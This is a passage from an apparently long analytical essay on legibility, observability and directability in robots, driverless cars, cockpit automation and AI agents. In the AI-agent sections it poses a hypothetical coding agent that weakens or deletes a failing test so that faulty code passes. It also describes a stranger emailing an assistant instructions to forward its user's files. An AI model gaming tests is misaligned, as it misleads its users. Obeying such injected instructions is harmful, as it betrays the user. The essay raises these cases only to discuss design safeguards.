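Participants identified the cup sooner but did not finish the whole task significantly faster (p = 0.27). In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a thesis that describes the study in full, Dragan attributes this to hesitation. Video recordings showed that some people inferred the correct cup early but then looked back at the robot to make sure. They might stop checking as they came to trust the signal, but each participant filled only four orders with each kind of motion, too few to test this.

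Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable, and some called it "natural" or "direct" although it was less efficient. A few mistakenly recalled that the predictable motion had started toward the wrong cup. People who call a machine predictable may only mean that it was easy to work with, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for asking them to forecast what the machine will do.

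The benefits were larger in an experiment where the person and the robot controlled the same arm. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that help people with motor impairments operate a robot arm. The user steers with a joystick while the software infers which object they want and helps move the arm there. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help looks the same for both, so users cannot tell whether the robot has understood which object they want. They keep steering when they could let go.

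Liu and colleagues changed the software so that it also favored movements much more likely for the inferred object than for any other. It chooses one small movement at a time because the user may change direction at any moment. In a simulation with 20 participants, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked whether the robot had understood. Participants said yes in 38 percent of trials with ordinary assistance, 96 percent with medium legibility and 99 percent with high legibility. They also named the goal that the robot had inferred in 54 percent of trials with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance for two objects, and again in 96 and 99 percent with medium and high legibility.

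Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimeters apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27 percent, and they rated it more intuitive, at 8.3 out of 10 against 5.1. The average reach took 12 percent longer, at 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. People who tire easily may well accept an extra second if it means less steering.

The robot had usually understood the user correctly in these cases, and Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when it is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make such a mistake easier to see, but their software also cuts the user's share of control from 60 percent to as little as 20 percent as its confidence grows and the arm nears the object. A user who noticed the mistake might have trouble steering the arm away from the wrong object. The design could therefore reduce what Johnson and colleagues call directability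 while improving observability.

### Adjusting how much the motion reveals

Participants in the simulation by Liu and colleagues rated highly legible motion as more intuitive than motion of medium legibility but no better to collaborate with, and some found it too assertive. Designers may therefore want to choose a level of legibility that suits the task. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built software with a setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous motion to 1 for the most legible.

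The researchers first generated many different curved paths and ranked them by legibility, meaning how clearly each path pointed to its goal, with more weight on the early part. They then trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a usable result step by step, to draw a path for any chosen legibility setting. A second model converted the path into arm movements. In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, the arm always reached its target, and the calculated legibility rose smoothly with the setting. At the highest setting, the software roughly matched an earlier system designed only for maximum legibility. No people took part, so it is unknown whether an observer would notice the difference between one setting and the next.

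Software that can make a robot's goal clear can also hide it. Dragan used the legibility formula in reverse to make HERB's arm start toward the wrong bottle. In a game, 12 people tried to grab the robot's target bottle before it did. After two practice rounds without deception, the robot misled them. Their ratings of its trustworthiness fell, but five of the 12 thought it had not meant to deceive them. Some blamed the way its arm worked. Legible motion is useful evidence of a robot's goal only if its designers meant it to show the real goal, and people may not realize when it is meant to mislead them.

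### Where legibility did not help

Most of these experiments had two candidate goals. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) asked 40 people to guess which object a real robot was reaching for, first with five objects in a row and then with 20 crowded together. They compared one of the best existing planners for legible motion with a new one of their own. With both planners, people's guesses were much further from the correct object in the crowded scene. The new planner did better in the crowded scene, but the two performed about equally with five objects, so a test with only five would not have shown which planner to use in a crowded scene.

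A robot can reveal its goal clearly and still not tell people what they need to know. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway two meters wide while a robot came the other way. One version of the robot signaled its destination, as in most earlier work. Three others signaled which side they would pass on; one of these chose its side at random, and two adapted to the person's movements. A fifth version gave no deliberate signal.

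The researchers measured how far in advance the robot and the person were on course to pass each other at a comfortable distance, counting back from the moment they were closest. Signaling the destination did no better than giving no signal.

| Version of the robot | Seconds before the closest point | Competence rating (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts its side, based on how the two are moving around each other | 1.63 | 5.75 |
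| Adapts its side, based on a forecast of the person's path | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| Signals a side chosen at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| No deliberate signal | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Signals its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

Everyone could see that the robot was going to the other end of the hallway, but they needed to know which way to step. The two adaptive versions also did more to get out of the way, which may explain some of their advantage. It cannot easily explain why the version that chose its side at random, ignoring what the person was doing, still settled encounters almost a second earlier than the robot without a signal. However, participants rated the random version as no more competent, and some complained that it did not adapt to them.

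Goyal and colleagues then tested 45 other people, who had to listen to a recording and answer questions on a phone as they walked. The two adaptive versions again settled encounters earlier than the robot that gave no signal, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point compared with 0.81. Participants' ratings of the three did not differ significantly, so people seem to have responded to the robot's movements without forming much of an opinion about them. The researchers had expected legible motion to help more when people were distracted, but they found no evidence that it did. Their robot moved at only a third of a meter per second, which left even a distracted person plenty of time to react.

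Legible motion also failed to improve people's corrections in an experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. The researchers had expected it to help people correct a robot sooner and judge more accurately whether it would fail. Sixty participants each watched a robot try to place 64 colored shapes into matching holes, and could push its arm aside when they thought it was about to make a mistake. The robot was on course to succeed in 75 percent of trials for half of the participants and in 25 percent for the others. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

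They found no evidence of either benefit. When people corrected the more competent robot, it had an average of 16 percent of its path left with legible motion and 14 percent with predictable motion. For the less competent robot, the figures were 4 and 5 percent. The robot's record mattered much more. People failed to correct 11 percent of the less competent robot's mistakes, compared with 3 percent of the more competent robot's. They also interfered with 10 percent of the more competent robot's successful attempts, but 2 percent of the less competent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the more competent robot to a higher standard and gave the less competent one the benefit of the doubt.

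With ten people in each combination of competence and motion, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The kind of mistake may also have mattered. In half of the failures, the robot was going to miss the holes and put the shape down near the correct one. Legible motion helps observers tell known goals apart, and they don't have a spot beside the hole in mind as a goal. Even when people could see where the arm was going, they did not always use the opportunity to redirect it, and often waited until it was almost there.

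### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents also take first steps that fit several goals. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a failing software test pass. The agent could repair the program, or it could weaken the test so that the faulty program passes. Reading both files is an efficient start either way, so the user learns little from it about which one the agent intends, as with a robot's straight reach between two bottles. Writing a short script that reproduces the fault first takes an extra tool call, but it gives the user some reason to think the agent will repair the program. The worked example suggests that one extra step like this may be worthwhile, but that a long series of steps taken to show intent probably would not be.

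The hallway result should also apply to AI assistants. A user who has asked an assistant to organize a busy week already knows its overall goal. They need to know which meeting it is about to move, in time to object. Like the robot that signaled its destination, an assistant that keeps restating its overall goal doesn't show its next step.

The formula is harder to apply to AI agents, because it needs a short list of known goals. People's guesses became much worse with twenty objects on a table, and an AI agent may do things that its user would never have listed. In the software example, the agent might delete the test. An observer who considered only repairing the program and weakening the test would divide all the probability between those two and be wrong.

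People also share a rough idea of what makes a reach efficient, since they have arms and can see distances, yet they still disagreed about HERB. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of path length. Its developer may have trained it to save time, tool calls or computing costs, or to optimize something else the user does not know about, so the user cannot tell a meaningful detour from an ordinary step. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that robots learn the cost function from an observer's own demonstrations, or that people get used to the robot's way of moving. In their early tests, familiarity helped with natural-looking motion but had severe limits, especially with less natural motion. It would help even less with an agent whose developer keeps updating the model.

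Finally, the legibility score is higher when a motion reveals the robot's goal early, which helps only someone who is watching at that moment. Dragan's thesis shows that even with a robot arm, a swing that is clear to a person opposite the robot may be hard to see from beside it. Goyal and colleagues' distracted walkers were still in the hallway and could respond to a robot that came toward them, but someone who gives an AI agent an hour's work and leaves the room will not notice a revealing tool call in the second minute. The agent can instead write down its intentions for the user to read later, but it may already have acted by then, and making a language model's text easy to check has a drawback of its own.

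## Driverless cars and the police officers who direct traffic

The operators, volunteers and joystick users in the earlier cases had all agreed to work with a robot. A driverless taxi also has to respond to people who made no such agreement, such as a police officer waving traffic past a crash, a firefighter closing a street or a crew repairing a freeway. These third parties don't own, operate or ride in the car. They direct human drivers with gestures, cones and flares, and drivers comply because traffic law obliges them to. The law takes the place of the basic compact, since strangers on a road have no chance to negotiate one.

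Directability therefore has to extend to these strangers. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published a strong safety record, but its cars have repeatedly failed to go where road crews and police wanted them to.

### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars on a San Francisco highway. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive across the lanes to slow or hold back the vehicles behind them. A video of the incident spread widely.

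California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The DMV's regulations, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define an imminent hazard as a condition substantially likely to lead to severe injury before an investigation could finish, so the DMV could act before anyone got hurt.

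Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It stopped offering driverless freeway rides the same day in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California ban did not apply. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problems.

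According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, similar incidents in May led to an earlier restriction, a nationwide pause and corrective measures by Waymo, and freeway rides gradually returned from late July. The DMV said the cars kept entering construction zones despite the changes. ABC News reported no explanation for this from Waymo or the DMV. The software may have missed the closures, or detected them and misjudged which lanes were open. The traffic break posed a different problem, because the movement of the patrol cars was itself the instruction. A driverless car could detect the patrol cars and still misunderstand the officers if it treated those cars as slow vehicles to overtake.

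### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

This kind of analysis compares two crash rates per mile. A company can count its own cars' crashes and miles, but it has to estimate the human rate, and that estimate depends on which drivers, roads and crashes it considers comparable. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but its estimate of the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole 82 percent difference.

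Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. The record also may not show how well the cars drive on freeways, since most of the miles probably come from city streets. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025.

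The November incidents would not count against Waymo in these figures because they involved no crash. A car that stopped in front of a fire engine would not count either, however long the delay. Waymo's cars can therefore injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still endanger a road crew that has no way to keep them out. The ban may lead to more crashes on freeways by putting some passengers into cars with human drivers, who crash more often, but it does not cover city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

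### Remote assistance

The safety record also includes the work of people who help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that when the driving software needs information, it sends a question to a remote assistant, whose advice it can use or reject. Assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. A US-based Event Response Team handles more complex work, such as coordinating with emergency responders. Waymo told Congress in a letter that only this team could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

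In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If the whole fleet were on the road, they could give each car an average of 1.4 minutes of attention per hour. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but outsiders cannot check. Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's sharply critical report on the industry, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

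The arrangement has the same weakness as Fong's robot, which asked for help only when it registered uncertainty. A car that confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not send a question. An officer in the road cannot start the exchange, because the car has to ask first.

Letting the software reject advice can protect against an assistant who is wrong or has an outdated view of the road, but it does not always work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The software can also reject correct advice. If it rejects a police officer's instruction that an assistant has passed on, the officer can no longer direct the car.

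The senator's office also worries about transmission delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. Both delays are short compared with the time a car may wait for a free assistant.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that this is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. It also acknowledges that the requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of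 cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended service in the area, told the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

A small team can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. During the outage, many of them sent the same request at once. Suppose that 70 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, and that 500 cars send one at the same moment. The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last cars wait about three and a half minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection. Requesting help is a sensible precaution for each car, but many cars waiting at once can block a street.

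The order in which the assistants answer the cars also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car does not help until the one in front has moved. Smith also suggested that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or lost contact with them if wireless service had failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage did disrupt cellular networks. Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog and did not mention lost connections. It did not publish how many cars stopped or how long they waited, so outsiders cannot compare the failures with the 7,000 successful crossings.

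Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It described the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early days that no longer suited the size of its fleet. The change should shorten the queue of requests in the next outage because the cars will need less help, but it does not make it easier for a firefighter to move a car.

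It may also do little in a different kind of emergency. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

### California's time limits

California had already passed a law on the subject, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. The San Francisco Fire Department supported the bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), its sponsor. The resulting section of the Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect on July 1, 2026. In April 2026, the California DMV adopted detailed regulations, including *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The law and regulations set several deadlines for companies that operate driverless cars.

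| What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answer its telephone line for emergency officials | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official who uses the car's two-way voice link to a remote operator | 30 seconds |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes after an official's message |
| Tell officials how to send such messages | 30 business days after they give notice |
| Forward a police notice of a traffic violation to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer requests priority |

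The remote operator must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Police and firefighters must also have access to the manual override in any car that has one. These powers go further than ordinary remote assistance because an official's order is binding, not advisory. They also belong to outsiders, whereas the duties in European AI law to make a system stoppable serve the people assigned to oversee it.

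The deadlines make part of directability measurable, but only the company's response, not the car's. An operator who answers within 30 seconds may need much longer to get a car out of the way, and a company meets the two-minute limit by sending the instruction, even if some of its cars are still in the area. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute on this point after companies and others commented that the draft went too far. The DMV's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is stricter in tone. It states that cars inside the area must leave, that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to restrictions on a company's permit. Neither document sets a deadline for all the cars to have left.

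All these duties had been in force for four months when the cars entered the closure on Route 101. The duties suit a blocked city street better than a freeway. A car traveling at 60 miles per hour covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so an officer running a traffic break cannot rely on a phone call. The statute helps road crews even less, because it defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected event, which excludes planned roadwork. Its list of emergency officials names dispatchers, police and first responders but not construction workers, although the list is open-ended.

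A crew therefore depends on the car to recognize its cones and signs. The regulations require manufacturers to certify that their software is designed to detect and respond to road situations in compliance with traffic law, but they set no measurable test for this comparable to the 30-second limit. The DMV collects evidence afterwards, through police notices and quarterly reports of immobilized cars. Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, but that keeping a tally of citations might be enough to change its behavior. The freeway ban was a much heavier penalty. The regulations let the DMV impose such a restriction immediately and lift it once the company's data show that it has dealt with the problem.

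The voice link may face a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech, a law blog, points out that the link is a vehicle design requirement, and that federal rules on vehicle design may override state ones.

Even good channels for directing driverless cars take up third parties' time. By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and the company gives them nothing in return. Officers need no such training to direct human drivers, who understand a raised hand. Smith argues that emergency services in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing the industry.

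### Third parties and AI agents

AI agents affect third parties too. An assistant that reorganizes its user's week sends messages to colleagues who never agreed to deal with it. If it keeps moving the same meeting, they can reply to the assistant but may have no way to reach a person who can stop it. The California model would give them a person to contact who must respond within a set time and can halt the agent.

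Obeying third parties directly would be much riskier, because a stranger could email the assistant and tell it to forward its user's files. Police officers have uniforms, vehicles and legal authority, and a remote operator can question a caller before moving a car. An AI agent often has only the text of a message to judge by, and anyone could have written it. California's regulations address the equivalent risk for cars by requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against false commands. An AI agent would need a comparable way to establish who is entitled to redirect it, and in which matters.

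## Airline pilots who lost track of the autopilot's mode

Airline pilots have a display that names the current state of the automation, but they can still miss what it shows. On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. None of the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling the airplane's speed, although their displays had shown this for more than a minute.

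### How modes change

Pilots direct a modern airliner largely by typing the route, altitudes and speeds into its flight management system, which works out a path. The autopilot follows the path by moving the airplane's control surfaces, and the automatic throttle sets engine power by moving the thrust levers. If an air traffic controller asks for a change, such as a lower speed, the pilots can set a new target on a control panel and press a button to choose how the airplane should reach it.

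Each of these ways of flying is a mode, a setting that determines how the system responds to a given input or situation. Suppose the pilots of a 777 have set a target altitude of 3,000 feet. In vertical speed mode, the airplane climbs or descends at the rate they choose. In flight level change mode, it climbs under power if it is below 3,000 feet and descends with its engines idling if it is above.

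An autopilot can change modes without a command from the pilot. It switches from climbing to level flight when the airplane reaches the target altitude, and some systems change modes to keep the airplane from flying too slowly. When a pilot selects a new autopilot mode, the mode of the automatic throttle can change too. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations at the top of each pilot's main display, shows the current modes. *Automation Monitoring* (2000), a presentation on how pilots use these displays, warns that pilots may miss changes because the strip is separate from the panel where they select modes.

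A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. In *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics*, Lee lists three things that make mode errors more likely, which are indirect mode changes, inadequate feedback and inconsistent behavior. All three are relevant to the Asiana crash.

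### What pilots notice

Researchers had documented the problem two decades earlier. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, combined a survey of pilots with an experiment on how well pilots understood the flight management system and kept track of it. The survey asked pilots to describe specific incidents, and the researchers also observed pilots learning to fly an airplane with a computerized cockpit. Sarter and Woods reported in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* that training gave pilots enough knowledge to operate the system in standard situations. But pilots said that mode changes they had not commanded surprised them, both when the airplane reached a target and when the system changed modes to protect the airplane.

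A survey like this shows what kinds of surprises occur but not how often, and pilots cannot report a mode change they never noticed. Sarter and Woods later used another survey and a full flight simulation to study pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation acts more independently. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, so they were not limited to one manufacturer's design.

In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded where twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour simulated flight that included difficult events involving the automation. The pilots checked basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the modes. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected or to notice one that had changed automatically. In other cases, they looked at the mode but did not work out what it meant for the airplane. A brighter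 display might help pilots notice mode changes, but it would do little for a pilot who reads the abbreviation and misunderstands it.

### The last 84 seconds of flight 214

The pilot flying the Asiana airplane was an experienced captain who was still learning the 777. The pilot supervising him was on his first trip as an instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them as an observer. The runway's glideslope, a radio beam that guides airplanes down at the correct angle, was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent from the view outside and their other instruments. They came in too high.

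The pilot flying selected flight level change mode, expecting the engines to idle and the airplane to descend faster. But less than a minute earlier, he had set the target altitude to 3,000 feet, the height they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. The airplane was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into hold mode, in which it does not move the levers.

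Until then, the automation had always controlled the airplane's speed. In speed mode, the automatic throttle does this with engine power. In flight level change mode, the autopilot does it by raising or lowering the nose. The pilots did not know that, with the autopilot off and the automatic throttle in hold mode, only they could control the speed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders. The times in the table come from its report, as quoted in Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*.

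| Seconds before impact | Event | Mode of the automatic throttle |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | The pilot flying selects flight level change, and the airplane starts to climb | Changes from speed to thrust |
| 81 | The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot | Thrust |
| 77 | The thrust levers reach idle | Changes to hold |
| 72 | The target speed changes to 137 knots | Hold |
| 35 | The airplane passes 500 feet at 137 knots, still slowing | Hold |
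| 18 | The airplane passes 200 feet at about 120 knots | Hold |
| 11 | An alert sounds at 114 knots | Hold |
| 7 | The instructor pushes the levers forward | Changes to thrust two seconds later |

When hold mode began, a green box appeared around the word "HOLD" for ten seconds. During those seconds, the two pilots talked about other settings and chose a new target speed, which had no effect on the throttle. The word stayed on the display for about 72 seconds in all. None of the three pilots later recalled seeing the throttle's mode change.

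The same word had appeared a few minutes earlier, when the throttle was also in hold mode, but it was harmless then because the autopilot was on and controlling the speed. To recognize the danger, the pilots would have had to connect the word with the fact that the autopilot was now off.

They also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays steering guidance. Because the autopilot was off, switching off both flight directors would have returned the throttle to speed mode. The instructor switched off the trainee's but left his own on. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the crash, notes that Boeing's manuals for the 777 did not mention this way of resetting the throttle.

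Noticing the word might not have been enough to save the flight. The pilot flying told investigators he believed that the automatic throttle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again once he let go of the levers. The display therefore failed to make the throttle's state observable to this crew, and his misunderstanding made its behavior unpredictable to him. Directability also failed, because although he could override the throttle at any time, he did not know that this would also switch off its speed control.

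### Crew, training and design

The NTSB's final report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), lists four probable causes, all of them failures by the crew. The pilots mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, did not monitor the speed adequately and abandoned the landing too late. The automation also contributed, because it was complex and Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it inadequately. The other contributing factors were fatigue, poor communication, inadequate supervision by the instructor and the trainee's lack of preparation for visual approaches.

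According to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014), Asiana blamed both its pilots and the throttles for the crash. Boeing replied that the throttles had worked properly and that only the pilots were to blame, but a throttle that works as designed can still surprise the people who rely on it.

There is a strong case for blaming the crew. Their displays showed the airplane's speed throughout, and the thrust levers were visibly at idle. Under Asiana's rules, they should have abandoned the landing at 500 feet because the airplane was descending too fast with too little power. (According to industry figures, though, crews go on to land in about 97 percent of unstable approaches.) Pilots had flown the 777 since 1995 without a fatal accident, so its throttle logic was evidently not enough to cause a crash by itself.

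The crew reacted slowly partly because they thought the throttle was controlling the speed. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. The pilots were also busy with the descent. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator quoted by Rosenkrans (2015) in *Lasting Impact*, explained that people check an automated value less often as their manual work increases, and that they look where they expect to find something important.

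Better training might have corrected that belief, but some instructors did not understand the throttle either. Investigators asked four of Asiana's instructor captains what the automatic throttle would do in a sequence like the one on flight 214. Two correctly answered that it would go into hold mode and stay there, one expected it to resume controlling the speed, and one did not know. Even a test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed in 2010 when the similar throttle on a Boeing 787 did not maintain speed. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals but not to the 777's.

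The throttle's behavior was also hard to predict. When the airplane flew too slowly, the throttle would turn itself back on if pilots had disconnected it with the usual switch, but not if they had left it connected in hold mode. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board at the time of the investigation, called this a paradox in an article for Informa Markets. He recalled that four years after the crash, he asked a 777 captain at another airline about it and got the wrong answer.

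Boeing included hold mode because it wanted pilots to have ultimate authority over the airplane, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. A pilot who deliberately pulls the levers back does not want a machine to push them forward again. NTSB investigator Roger Cox said in the same article that low-speed protection in hold mode would probably have added power 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

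The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA contains five recommendations on training pilots to understand automation and two on design. On design, the board asked for a review of how the 777 controls its speed, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive. It also asked for requirements for alerts that take account of the phase of flight. The 777's low-speed alert was meant for cruising, when the plane has plenty of height to recover. On flight 214, it sounded at about the last moment the pilots could still have climbed away.

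Sumwalt also wanted the board to recommend that Boeing redesign the throttle, but he lost the vote by three to one. Boeing later redesigned it anyway, with new software that gave the automatic throttle more authority and issued the low-speed alert earlier. The FAA (2022) found that the software had also introduced a fault. During one landing, a pilot pushed the levers forward to abandon the approach, and the automatic throttle pulled them back to idle when the pilot let go. A change meant to protect inattentive pilots had made the throttle harder to override, a danger that was far worse in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

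A rule in the Federal Register (2024) requires corrected software on 353 US airplanes, along with a fix for an unrelated wing problem. Airlines have until April 2027, almost 14 years after the crash, to comply. The FAA estimated that the software alone would cost up to $13,395 per airplane, and that some older airplanes that need new computers would require up to $762,500 in additional parts. These figures cover several repairs, but they show how expensive it can be to change a machine's behavior once it is in service.

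### Testing observability on people

The 777's display showed every mode, drew a box around each change and gave the airplane's actual speed, so a designer checking it against a written specification could have concluded that the automatic throttle was observable. Johnson and colleagues' definition of observability also requires partners to notice and interpret the signals, which only a test with people can establish.

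Eye tracking is useful in such a test, but it is not enough. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, point out that people can look at an indication without noticing or understanding it. They can also know something without looking directly at the display. A better test would pause a simulated flight soon after a mode change and ask the pilot what the airplane will do if its speed falls. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they stopped their robot arm halfway and asked users which goal it had inferred. The investigators' questions to Asiana's instructors were a rough version of this test, and two of the four instructors failed it.

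The test's result also depends on how busy, tired and experienced the pilot is. When the pilot flying selected flight level change, the instructor was probably occupied with the wing flaps, and the pilot flying did not announce his choice, although Asiana's procedures required it. The same display might have done well with a rested pilot who had nothing else to do. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of pilots did not feel fully comfortable with the automation until they had flown regular service for about three months. The pilot flying had logged only about 33 hours in the 777 before this trip.

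AI agents can also have modes. A coding agent might ask before every command in one setting and run commands without asking in another. A user who forgets which setting is active may type a half-formed idea, expecting the agent to ask first, and find that it has already changed the files. A small label showing the setting would satisfy a written specification, as "HOLD" did, and so would a permission prompt that a developer approves without reading. Lee warned in 2001 that mode errors could increase dramatically when people supervise large groups of software agents, because the agents' combined behavior may be hard to infer from what each one does.

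### Current practice in aviation

Mode changes still surprise airline crews. On a flight into Darwin in February 2025, the approach mode of an Embraer 190 unexpectedly disarmed, according to Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB (2025). The airplane strayed to either side of its course and was later too high and too fast, but the crew continued the approach. ATSB's *Unstable approach involving Embraer 190, VH-UZI* describes an earlier case near Brisbane, in which an automatic landing-approach mode disengaged at low altitude. The pilots spent about ten seconds trying to understand the change and restore the mode when they should have abandoned the landing. They descended too low before the captain corrected the path. Unlike the Asiana crew, they noticed the mode change, but dealing with it distracted them from flying.

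The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on human-AI teaming distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps a person reach their own goal, and the division of tasks is set in advance. In collaboration, the person and the system share a goal and can change who does what as they work. Collaboration is closer to joint activity as Klein and colleagues describe it, but it creates more occasions for confusion like that on flight 214, where the pilots became responsible for the speed without knowing it.

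SafeTeam, a research project funded by the European Union, has applied observability, predictability and directability to digital assistants for aviation. Its partners include an airline, a university, research institutes and Spain's aviation safety agency. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) presents a method for designers with little training in how people work with machines. The designers first break the existing work into tasks, then decide how the person and the assistant should share them, and finally look for risks in that arrangement. The researchers developed and revised the method alongside two practical cases.

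They deliberately kept it simple, aiming for 80 percent of the benefit at 20 percent of the cost, and they caution that it cannot ensure safety by itself. It produces a list of design considerations for later development. The list could include a requirement that the assistant announce every change in what it is doing, but designers would still have to test in a simulator whether busy pilots notice and understand the announcement.

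## Two automatic systems that take control from pilots

The automatic throttle on Asiana flight 214 did nothing when the pilots expected it to act. By contrast, in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in less than five months, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on F-16 fighters takes over even more completely. When the airplane is about to hit the ground, the system pulls it up, and test pilots came to trust it to do so. Both systems act without a command, so they are relevant to whether such machines still have to be observable, predictable and directable.

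### What MCAS was for

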